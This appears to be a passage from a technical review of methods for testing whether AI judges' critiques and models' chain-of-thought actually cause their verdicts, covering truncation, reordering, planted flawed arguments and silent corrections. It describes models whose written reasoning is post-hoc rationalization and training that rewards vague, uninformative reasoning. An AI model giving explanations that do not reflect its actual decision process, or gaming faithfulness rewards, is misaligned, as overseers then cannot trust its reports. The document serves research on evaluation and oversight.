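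The results also varied with the type of follow-up question. People gained 6 points when the new question added background facts, but lost 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. With about 100 questions of each type, differences this small could be chance. The models' gains also varied by question type, and the types that helped the weaker model most did not always help the stronger one most. A single figure for how useful a judge's critiques are would therefore depend heavily on which new cases the experimenter chose.

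The studies also disagree on whether explanations are more useful when written before or after the answer. In this study, explanations written afterwards were about as useful to language models as step-by-step reasoning, and the two were also close in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reasoning written before the answer improved predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards improved them by only 3 to 4.5. That gap may have more to do with how much of the passage each kind of text discussed than with when it was written. A critique written before the verdict therefore may not predict a judge's future verdicts any better than one written after.

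### Rules that summarize a judge

An experimenter can work out rules that describe a judge's behaviour, instead of asking the judge for its reasons, and test how well those rules predict its verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges that decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Its method has two parts, CLoVE and GloVE.

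CLoVE explains individual verdicts. In one example, a judge wrongly called the request "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. A separate language model proposes concepts that would support each possible verdict. An older technique called LIME then estimates which words in the request influenced the judge, and another model discards any concept that those words don't support. The remaining concepts form a two-sided rule, in which the judge called the request harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the cooking context.

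GloVE turns many such rules into a short list. It groups similar concepts, gives each group a common label and checks that the label follows from the concepts it replaces. It also preserves the links between the two sides, so that a user can see which considerations are usually outweighed. For example, if the judge often gives a verdict of "harmful" despite a fictional setting, the developer might add an exception for fiction to the judge's instructions.

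Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of the judge's verdicts that the rules reproduce. For Granite Guardian, a judge from IBM, it ranged from 71% to 98% across seven data sets. For Llama Guard, a judge from Meta, it ranged from 57% on one set to 97% on others. The rules clearly outperformed an earlier rule-extraction method on most sets for Granite Guardian, but the earlier method was slightly better on several sets for Llama Guard.

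The highest fidelity figures need to be compared with a baseline. If a judge calls 97% of the requests in a data set harmful, a rule that labels every request harmful will have a fidelity of 97%. Granite Guardian's 98% was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it may be weak evidence of the rules' quality. The scores around 70% on more varied data are probably a better guide to how much of the judge's behavior the rules capture.

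A user study found only marginal increases in people's understanding of the judge and their satisfaction with the explanations. Like the confident but inaccurate predictions about GPT-4, this result suggests that rules that let a computer reproduce a judge's verdicts may help a person much less.

The judge writes none of these concepts, so the fidelity scores are not evidence about its own rationales, but they are a useful standard of comparison. If an outsider's rules predict a judge's verdicts as well as its own critiques do, the critiques offer no special insight into the judge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* makes this kind of comparison for question answering. A template that just quoted the sentence measured to have the most influence on the model improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, several times as much as the explanations the models wrote after answering.

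### A new-case test for a pairwise judge

The methods above can be combined into a stricter test than the one in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. For the judge in the bread example, which preferred the longer of two correct answers and called it more accurate, the experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Write new pairs in which length and accuracy vary separately, and have the judge compare each pair several times with the answers in both orders.
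2. Have a reader predict the verdicts from the original pair, the original verdict and the new pairs.
3. Have the reader predict them again with the judge's critique.
4. Repeat step 3 with a critique from another judge that reached the same original verdict.

The table shows what would happen with 100 new pairs of each kind. It assumes that a judge chooses the answer it favours 90% of the time, whether it goes by length or by accuracy, and chooses at random when the answers don't differ in that respect. The reader believes the critique and always expects the more accurate answer to win.

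| New pairs | Correct if the judge goes by length | Correct if the judge goes by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more accurate | 90 | 90 |
| Shorter answer is more accurate | 10 | 90 |
| Equally accurate, different lengths | 50 | 50 |
| Equally long, different accuracy | 50 | 90 |
| All 400 | 200 (50%) | 320 (80%) |

In this mixture, a false reason gives the reader no advantage over guessing. The experimenter should still report each row, because the problem is visible in the second and fourth rows but not in the first. The test should also keep the third row, because the judge's verdicts on those pairs show a length bias most clearly.

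Comparing steps 2 and 3 might show that the critique lowers the reader's accuracy. A perceptive reader would notice that the original answers were equally accurate but very different in length, and might suspect a length bias. If it predicted that the longer answer would always win, it would be right in 320 of the 400 cases. If it then read and believed the critique, it would be right in 200. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%, giving an NSG of $-0.30/0.20 = -1.5$. A less perceptive reader that was guessing in step 2 would lose no accuracy. This is one way explanations could mislead strong readers more than weak ones, as Karvonen and colleagues found.

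Step 4 separates what the critique reveals about this judge from what it reveals about bread. If the judge goes by accuracy, another judge's critique that also praises accuracy will help the reader just as much. The first judge's critique could still be true, but the reader's success would not be evidence of self-knowledge. To find such evidence, the experimenter would need judges with different standards.

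The hardest step is writing the new pairs, because an edit can change more than intended. Adding a factual error may also make an answer less fluent, and padding may make it duller as well as longer. Experimenters can limit this by collecting many existing answers to the same question and pairing those that differ in the respects being tested, much as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* chose neighbouring records. Existing answers are more realistic than edited ones, but they differ in more ways at once. Using both kinds of pair would show whether a result depends on the editing.

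## Experiments that cut the rationale short or put the verdict first

A reader can predict a judge's verdict from its critique even if the judge didn't need the critique to reach that verdict. The truncation test checks directly whether the judge needed it. Researchers developed this test on models that answer questions. The experiments on judges described below instead left out the critique or moved it after the verdict.

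### How the truncation test works

The test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who called it early answering. For a judge, it has four steps:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, writes its critique and gives a verdict.
2. The experimenter cuts the critique at several points, such as 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. The cut at 0% leaves nothing.
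3. The judge gets the case again with the shortened critique already in place, and must give a verdict at once without writing any more.
4. The experimenter plots how often the new verdicts match the original ones against the share of the critique that remained.

Lanham and colleagues cut their model's reasoning after every sentence, which was practical because it averaged only four sentences. Cutting at fixed fractions of the length makes it easier to compare rationales of different lengths. Here are invented results for 100 pairs of answers.

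| Share of the critique kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the original | 60 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 100 |

This judge depends on its critique to some extent. A hidden-decision judge, whose verdict is fixed before it writes anything, would match 100 times at every cut. Lanham and colleagues summarized the curve by the area above it, which is 0 for the hidden-decision judge and 0.175 for this judge.

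Counting matches misses smaller effects. If a cut lowers the probability of B from 0.99 to 0.60, the most likely verdict is still B. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore measured the fall in log-probability. Write $x$ for the case, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the sentences of the rationale and $v$ for the original verdict. The score for removing sentence $i$ and everything after it is

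$$s_i = \log p(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

In the example just given, the score is $\log(0.99/0.60) \approx 0.50$.

Both scores tend to be low for pairwise judges because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that guessed at every cut in the table would still match about 50 times, so its area would be about 0.44. With five options, guessing would give about 0.70. The log-probability score cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if a cut leaves the judge undecided between two answers. This may partly explain why Swaroop and colleagues found such different scores for different kinds of question. Three models that they had fine-tuned only for accuracy averaged 2.5 to 4.0 on grade-school mathematics problems, but only 0.15 to 0.21 on yes-or-no questions.

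### Answers often settle early

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and the area was 0.44. On three sets of elementary science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time and the areas were 0.02 to 0.07.

How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. A set of logic questions had the second-largest area, 0.26, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point. As with the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, many individual answers can change while the average stays about the same.

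*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where answers based on only the early part of the text usually matched the final answer.

Newer models write much longer reasoning, but their answers often settle early too. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The table shows how often the answer never changed, for Qwen3-4B and across five models, one of which the researchers ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

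| Task | Qwen3-4B | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 59–73% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 24% | 13–38% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 63–100% |
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 96–100% |

These figures exclude brief changes that the model soon reversed. Counting them raises the share of multiple-choice questions on which Qwen3-4B changed its answer from 33% to 41%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to stop the reasoning once the answer seemed settled. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

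None of the four tasks involved judging. A pairwise verdict is more like choosing from a list than calculating a number, so many verdicts could well be settled before the critique begins. But the share of answers settled early varies too much between tasks to safely assume a figure for judges.

An early cut can also be misleading if the critique opens with its conclusion. If the first sentence is "B is the stronger answer," a judge that keeps only this sentence will probably choose B, and the curve will be flat from then on, even though the verdict may depend entirely on that sentence. This is the leakage problem again, except that the judge itself now receives the leaked verdict. The cut at 0% avoids this problem, so an experimenter should report its result separately as well as the area.

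### Judges that give no explanation

In the most drastic form of the test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced all of the reasoning from question-answering models with three dots and recorded whether the answer changed. The nearest equivalent for a judge is a prompt that asks only for a verdict.

The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* became less consistent when the prompt told them not to explain first. The paper's main measure of consistency is how often a judge contradicts itself when the two answers swap places. A second measure is how many of the judge's verdicts on six answers to the same question would have to change to produce a coherent ranking.

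Neither measure shows how many verdicts the explanation changed. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare verdicts with and without an explanation on the same pairs, with the answers in the same order. The comparison also needs a control, because judges can change their verdicts even when only the order of the answers changes. When all the answers came from one model and were therefore similar in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 57%. If a judge changes 20 of 100 verdicts when it stops explaining, the experimenter should check how many it changes when it writes a fresh explanation.

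Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that a judge's own writing can influence its judgments. The judge first wrote a list of grading criteria for each question, then used the same list for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced its self-contradictions by 16%. The list isn't a rationale, though, because the judge wrote it before comparing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues had judges mark one answer against one criterion at a time, and gave each judge the same case five times. The verdicts were most repeatable when the judge wrote no critique. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about swapping, because a judge can be repeatable without being consistent when the answers swap places. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but it picks a different answer whenever the two are swapped.

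The drop in repeatability may even be a sign that the verdict depends on the critique. A judge words its critique differently on each run, so if the verdict follows the critique, some verdicts will vary too. This is weak evidence because the prompts also differed, and that alone can affect verdicts.

### Putting the verdict first

Zhang and colleagues also compared how three judge formats affected training. The judge wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or only a verdict. They used each judge's verdicts as rewards for training two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and had a stronger model grade the trained models on four sets of medical and scientific questions. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets made 16 settings.

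Putting the verdict first gave the best result in 12 of them. The table counts a tie for both formats.

| Format | Times best with Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Times best with GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Verdict, then critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Verdict only | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The advantage therefore appears mainly with the weaker judge. With that judge, verdict-first training raised one model's score on a set of research questions from 0.371 to 0.414. With GPT-OSS-20B, many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

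Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, mistakes in the critique may carry over into the verdict. If so, the judge's verdicts depend on the critique, and this makes them worse. The paper's figures only partly support this explanation. Leaving out the critique should keep its mistakes from affecting the verdict just as well as moving it after the verdict, but the weaker judge did better with the verdict-only format than with the critique-first format in only four of the eight settings.

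The verdict-first format also did better than the verdict-only format in seven of those eight settings and tied in the eighth. The critiques can't have caused this, because they came after the verdicts and the training used only the verdicts. As with Jin and Chen's code reviewers, asking for an explanation may have changed the verdicts, though the difference could also be due to chance.

A critique written after the verdict may still score very well on a rationale-only test, as the verdict-first judge's critiques did in the earlier example, because the verdict is already in the judge's context and the judge can generate reasons that fit it.

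The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' measure of critique–verdict consistency, on which the verdict-first format usually scored higher. They gave a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and used it to check whether the critique supported the verdict. The score is the share of judgments that passed this check.

Some newer judges can reason at length before they print a reply, as GPT-OSS-20B did in Datta and colleagues' experiments. Such a judge may compare the answers before giving its verdict, even when the verdict comes first in its output. This hidden reasoning could influence the verdict, but the critique printed afterwards could not. An experimenter who wants to test the hidden reasoning has to truncate it rather than the critique.

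### Does important reasoning also lead a reader to the answer?

A truncation test and a reader test can give different results for the same text, because a judge might write a clear argument that has no effect on its verdict, or rely on notes that nobody else can follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both properties in models that solve puzzles and mathematics problems.

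Their truncation score, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), uses a cut after every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer when it has only the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the cut makes no difference. The two-option problem arises here too. If a pairwise judge stayed at even odds until the last moment and then chose B with probability 0.99, its CIR would be only about 0.19 in natural logarithms. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues treated scores below 0.15 as low, though they mostly chose tasks with more than two possible answers.

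The other score, sufficiency of reasoning, uses GPT-4o-mini as a verifier. The researchers deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. The verifier then worked out one answer from the reasoning alone and another from the reasoning together with the question. The reasoning scored 1 if the two answers matched and 0 otherwise.

This is close to a rationale-only test, but the formula compares the verifier's answers with each other, not with the model's answer. If a judge's critique clearly favours A but its verdict is B, the verifier might conclude A both times. The critique would then score 1 for sufficiency but fail a rationale-only test.

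The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Generative reward models that are rewarded only for correct verdicts run the same risk with their critiques.

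Causal importance and sufficiency often moved together. On eight tasks where both scores were near zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model. After further training on correct answers, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Rewarding the model for either one also generally raised the other.

The two scores did not always agree. Across the 40 tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. As the model got better at a task, its reasoning tended to become easier to follow but did not reliably become more important to its answers. The main analysis does not report a direct correlation between the two scores, so it is hard to say how often one could stand in for the other,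 and an experimenter testing a judge should measure both.

### A cut removes information as well as influence

The main objection to the truncation test is that cutting a rationale removes information any reader would find useful, along with text that may have guided the verdict. If the verdict changes after the cut, it may have depended on the argument's steps, or the judge may have lost a fact stated in the deleted text.

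How serious this objection is depends on what the test is for. If the test is only meant to show whether the verdict would have been different without the text, losing information is one way the text can affect the verdict. But the objection is strong if an experimenter takes a high score to mean that the critique is a good record of how the judge reasoned.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of using truncation scores as training rewards. They trained versions of Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle. One version earned rewards only for correct answers, and the others earned an extra reward when a correct answer also scored high on a test of the reasoning. One of these used Lanham and colleagues' test, another used CIR, and a third used the researchers' own score, CRoS, which is based on changing the order of the steps.

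| Reward | Average length in tokens | Informative steps | Accuracy on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% |
| With early answering | 350 | 41% | 34.2% |
| With CIR | 316 | 31% | 34.2% |
| With CRoS | 1,762 | 54% | 46.8% |

The models with truncation rewards wrote far less, and less of what they wrote was informative. Only 27% and 30% of their reasoning explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the model trained with CRoS. On the unseen puzzles, they were less accurate than the model before any training, which scored 37.0%. The researchers suggest that a model can earn the reward by leaving out useful information, because its answer is then closer to a guess and more likely to change wherever the reasoning is cut.

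For a judge, the equivalent would be a short, vague critique with the decisive remark in the last sentence. Nearly every cut would remove that remark and change some verdicts, so the judge would get an excellent truncation score even though its critique contained very little information for the reader.

This is a good reason not to train judges on truncation scores. It is weaker evidence against using the test on a judge without such training, which has had no incentive to write this way. The harm may also depend on the set-up. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also used CIR as a reward, cutting the text at every tenth of its length to save computation. Their models kept their accuracy and wrote more of the intermediate steps that the task required. The two teams used different models and tasks, and only the *CRoS* team restricted the extra reward to correct answers.

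CRoS tries to keep the information and disturb only the argument. The experimenter splits the reasoning into lines, shuffles them thoroughly and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. If $\ell(r)$ is the average log-probability per token of that answer given the original reasoning $r$, and $\tilde r^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde r^{(M)}$ are shuffled versions, the score is

$$F = \ell(r) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\tilde r^{(j)}\big).$$

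Yu, Chen and colleagues used two shuffled versions of each piece of reasoning. To compare the methods, they took a sentence that reveals the answer and inserted it at different points in the reasoning. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence was, while the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. They regard this stability as an advantage because they think the sentence's position should not matter. But early answering is a truncation test, meant to detect when an answer becomes settled, and revealing the answer at the start does make the later steps less necessary. The two scores are also on different scales, so their ranges are not directly comparable.

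During training, the researchers calculated the probabilities for the CRoS score with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The score therefore measures how useful the order of the steps is to that copy, and a high score does not mean that the trained model relies on its reasoning.

Training with CRoS also had drawbacks. The model followed misleading hints more often than any of the others, scoring 0.218 compared with 0.139 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. It also declined unanswerable questions less often. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its written reasoning is more easily misled by what that reasoning contains. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why critique-first judging did badly with a weak judge, and it means that greater dependence on the text is not always an improvement.

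Shuffling is also a poor fit for many critiques. A mathematical derivation needs its steps in order, but a critique might consist of one remark about accuracy, one about completeness and one about clarity, which support the same verdict in any order. A judge that relied on all three would score close to zero on CRoS. An experimenter would have to change the claims in the remarks to detect that reliance.

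## Experiments that change what the rationale says

In an edit test, the experimenter replaces the judge's critique with an altered one and lets the judge continue from there.

### Four kinds of edit

Suppose a judge compares two answers about why bread dough rises and writes: "A calls yeast a mineral. B correctly explains fermentation. Both are easy to read." It then chooses B. The table shows this critique after four edits, with the verdict to expect from a text-led judge, which decides entirely from what is on the page, and from a hidden-decision judge, which chose B before it wrote anything.

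| Edit | Critique after the edit | Text-led judge | Hidden-decision judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the claims | "B calls yeast a mineral. A correctly explains fermentation. Both are easy to read." | A | B |
| Insert an error | The original, plus the false claim "B also says that the dough traps oxygen." | Less sure of B, possibly A | B |
| Delete a step | "B correctly explains fermentation. Both are easy to read." | B, perhaps less surely | B |
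| Paraphrase | "According to A, yeast is a mineral, whereas B gives a correct account of fermentation. Neither is hard to follow." | B | B |

Only the reversal gives a clear reason to expect different verdicts. Insertions and deletions may merely make the judge less confident, so, as with truncation, an experimenter should measure probabilities as well as verdicts. The paraphrase is a control that should change nothing under either hypothesis, so any changed verdicts show how much new wording alone affects the judge.

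*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, divides contradictory edits more finely, into flipped logic, reversed facts, negated premises and inverted causes. Its score is 1 minus the semantic similarity of the answers before and after the edit. This would work poorly for a judge, because "A is better" and "B is better" are very similar sentences. Comparing the verdicts directly is simpler, since only two are possible.

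### Edits to everything except the critique

Very few published studies edit a judge's own written rationale. Researchers have edited related text for other purposes. Sun and colleagues edited critiques to test a method of scoring them, and *C2-Faith* (2026) altered reasoning that judges had to grade, to see whether the judges could find the errors.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion but kept the conversation and the answer the same. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict. It did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor, though the researchers checked them by hand. A judge that often ignores a change in its instructions might also ignore a change in its critique.

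*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decided whether a patient could join a clinical trial and gave reasons for each rejection. When the researchers changed the patient's record so that those reasons no longer held, the models often rejected the patient anyway. Even a model prompted to list every change that would make the patient eligible reversed only 57.7% of its rejections. This result concerns how accurately the rationales identify causes, since the original reasons evidently weren't the only obstacles.

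Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to an edit test on a judge, in *Judging in Latent Space*. Their judge reasons in a short series of numerical vectors instead of a written critique. For 398 pairs of answers, they changed one criterion in the judge's instructions to favour a particular answer and recorded the resulting vectors. They then gave the judge its original instructions with the recorded vectors. As a control, they did the same with a criterion they had only paraphrased. They conclude that the vectors carry information about the criteria through to the verdict. The same design would work with written critiques.

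### Planting a flawed argument

The largest edit test on written reasoning is RFEval, by Han and colleagues, which covers twelve open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. One of its seven tasks, deciding whether a scientific paper is acceptable, is close to what an AI judge does.

For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and graduate students checked a sample of 70. The tested model first solved the problem normally. It then started again with the flawed argument inserted at the start of its own reasoning, and continued from there to an answer.

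Han and colleagues call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance. An output is *stance-consistent* if its reasoning, explanation and answer all have the same stance, or if any change of stance comes with an explicit account of what was wrong before. The reasoning has *causal influence* if planting the argument changes the stance of either the model's new reasoning or its answer. Write $o$ for the normal output, $o'$ for the output after the edit, $\chi$ for stance consistency and $\kappa$ for causal influence, each equal to 1 or 0. The output counts as faithful if

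$$\chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o,o') = 1.$$

Suppose a model normally accepts a paper, and the experimenter plants an argument for rejecting it. If the normal output was consistent, the definitions classify the possible responses as follows.

| What the model writes after the planted argument | Answer | Consistent | Causal influence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further reasons to reject | Reject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
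| Further reasons to reject | Accept, with no explanation | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons to accept, ignoring the planted argument | Accept | No | No | No |
| An explanation of the flaw, then reasons to accept | Accept | Yes | No | No |

By this measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the edit. Some models, for example, returned to their original answer without saying what was wrong with the planted argument, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. A lack of causal influence was a less common failure, so the figure doesn't mean that half the answers were independent of the reasoning.

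Faithfulness ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. It was lowest on programming (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a model has to fix a mistake to finish the problem, and highest on legal questions (70%). The published average for paper review is 58%, but this appears to include Qwen3-8B, which scored 3% because it often wrote no reasoning. Without that model, it would be about 69%. That is encouraging for AI judges, but the planted argument opposed the model's normal stance in fewer than half of the paper reviews. The researchers had to leave out the rest, and the models may behave differently on those papers.

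The score was also nearly unrelated to accuracy after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks. A judge's agreement with human verdicts may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would respond to edits.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer *necessity*. They also gave the models each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that produced the original answer *sufficiency*.

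When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 2%. GPT-5.4 was at the other extreme, with a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98%. It wrote five sentences about a review that said "very, very slow", and each sentence alone was enough to give the answer "negative".

Low necessity can mean that the text has no influence or that it repeats itself. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics problems was 94 points higher with written reasoning than without, yet removing any single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A critique that gives four reasons to prefer B could show the same low necessity, because deleting one reason leaves the other three.

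Deletion is more informative when the reasons conflict. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial tasks and used them to test three models that had shown low necessity on ordinary reviews. Necessity was 3% to 18% when a task contained a single clue to the answer, and rose to 28% to 35% when there were clues on both sides, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For a judge, the best critiques to test this way would be ones that credit both answers, such as "A is clearer, but B is more complete."

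Basu and Chakraborty attribute some models' high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect. RFEval scores fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B after developers added reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned versions. Both findings could be right, because a model could rely heavily on its own steps and still silently correct someone else's flawed argument. But Han and colleagues' results are better evidence about training, because they compared versions of the same model. Basu and Chakraborty compared models from different companies, and partly inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that it lacked this training.

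### Forcing the verdict, then forcing the justification

With most language models, an experimenter can supply the critique and request a verdict, but can't supply the verdict and have the model fill in the critique before it. A masked diffusion model can do both, because it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, and every position can influence every other.

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) used one such model, LLaDA-8B, to check 500 factual claims. The model read a claim with the relevant evidence, labelled it supported or refuted, and wrote a short justification. This task closely resembles judging, though it involves one text and a factual question.

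Without intervention, the model filled in its verdict within the first few steps, before generating most of the justification, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

Devasier then gave the model the wrong verdict, which it could not change, and had it write the accompanying justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). A different language model classified the justifications. The original model's own assessment of the evidence thus overrode the supplied verdict almost half the time.

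In the converse test, Devasier kept those same justifications fixed, left the verdict blank, and masked words such as "true" and "unsupported" so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The model's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86% to 89% when it worked normally. With justifications written by people, its accuracy was 97.1%.

If the verdict had followed the justification completely, accuracy would have been about 44%, since that is how often the justification argued for the right answer. If the justification had made no difference, accuracy would have stayed near its normal level. The actual accuracy of 57.3% is between the two and closer to complete dependence.

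Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect a general tendency to answer "refuted" when a justification looks faulty. Accuracy was 17.2% on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones, so the model answered "refuted" about three quarters of the time or more for both. The human justifications are also a generous comparison, because they may contain insights that the model would have missed. A fairer baseline would be the model's own ordinary justifications with the same words masked.

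Devasier also stopped the model from filling in its verdict until it had written most of the justification. Accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 71.9% when 90% of the justification had to come first. The model often had the right verdict early and changed it as its own mistakes accumulated. So a model can reach a verdict early and still be swayed by the text it writes afterwards. Similarly, a judge could clearly prefer B at first and still choose A after reading a critique that favours A. If editing theText changes the verdict, the text can override the initial preference, but the original verdict may still have come from that preference.

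### Models that follow the last line

An edit test can also give a strong result for the wrong reason. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examined experiments that corrupt parts of a worked solution to find out which steps a model relies on. Solutions in common mathematics benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24," so corrupting the final third usually changes that line too.

In Garcia's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the final third of the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of that drop seems to have come from corrupting the answer line rather than the last reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

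A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Correct steps helped when the answer line was wrong, but the answer line mattered much more.

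Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Without any solution, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so it needed the text. With the steps but no answer line, it answered 58% correctly, so it could often work from the steps. It was about as likely to follow a wrong answer line after steps it had written itself (69%) as after steps from the benchmark (63%). Position also mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

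The effect was much weaker in the largest model. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, three 7-billion-parameter models gave the wrong answer at least 98% of the time. Two 14-billion-parameter models did so 48% and 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Model size may matter less than these figures suggest, because Garcia worded the wrong line more forcefully for some of the smaller models than for the 32-billion-parameter one. Today's leading judges may well be unaffected, but developers also use judges of 3 to 8 billion parameters as reward models.

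A judge's critique often ends with a sentence like "so B is better", which works like an answer line. If an experimenter reverses the reasons but leaves that sentence, a judge that only copies its verdict will choose B and seem insensitive to the critique. If the experimenter also changes the sentence to "so A is better", the same judge will choose A and seem to follow the reasons, even though it still ignores them. An edited critique should therefore contain no stated verdict, whether from the original or added by the edit.

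Devasier's masking meets this requirement. RFEval's screening criteria don't exclude arguments that state their conclusion, so some of the influence that Han and colleagues measured may have come from the conclusion alone.

Removing the sentence can itself cause problems. Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." After this, Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases, and its accuracy fell to 6%. With this placeholder, corrupting the end of the solution raised accuracy. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect. An experimenter who puts a placeholder in a critique should first check its effect on unedited critiques.

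### Models that correct the edit

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine reasoning models in the middle of problems that they had previously solved. At five different points, they inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or other material, and let the model continue.

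The models nearly always recovered. In one problem about a two-digit number, the inserted text stated a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it went back to the conditions in the problem. Across the models, sentences expressing doubt became much more common right after an insertion and returned to their normal rate within about five sentences.

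In the example, the model responded to the false rule by writing a correction and continuing from it, so its answer stayed the same. The answer may still have depended on the text throughout. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would miss the correction and conclude that these models ignored their written reasoning.

Judges are especially likely to do this because the evidence is in front of them. If the edited critique says that B calls yeast a mineral, the judge can see from the two answers that A does. A good judge should write something like "In fact, A makes that mistake" and choose B. The edit test would then give it the same score as the hidden-decision judge, and a worse judge that believed the false claim would appear more faithful. RFEval has the same problem because it counts a model as unfaithful when it openly corrects the planted flaw and keeps its answer (see the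 last row of the earlier table).

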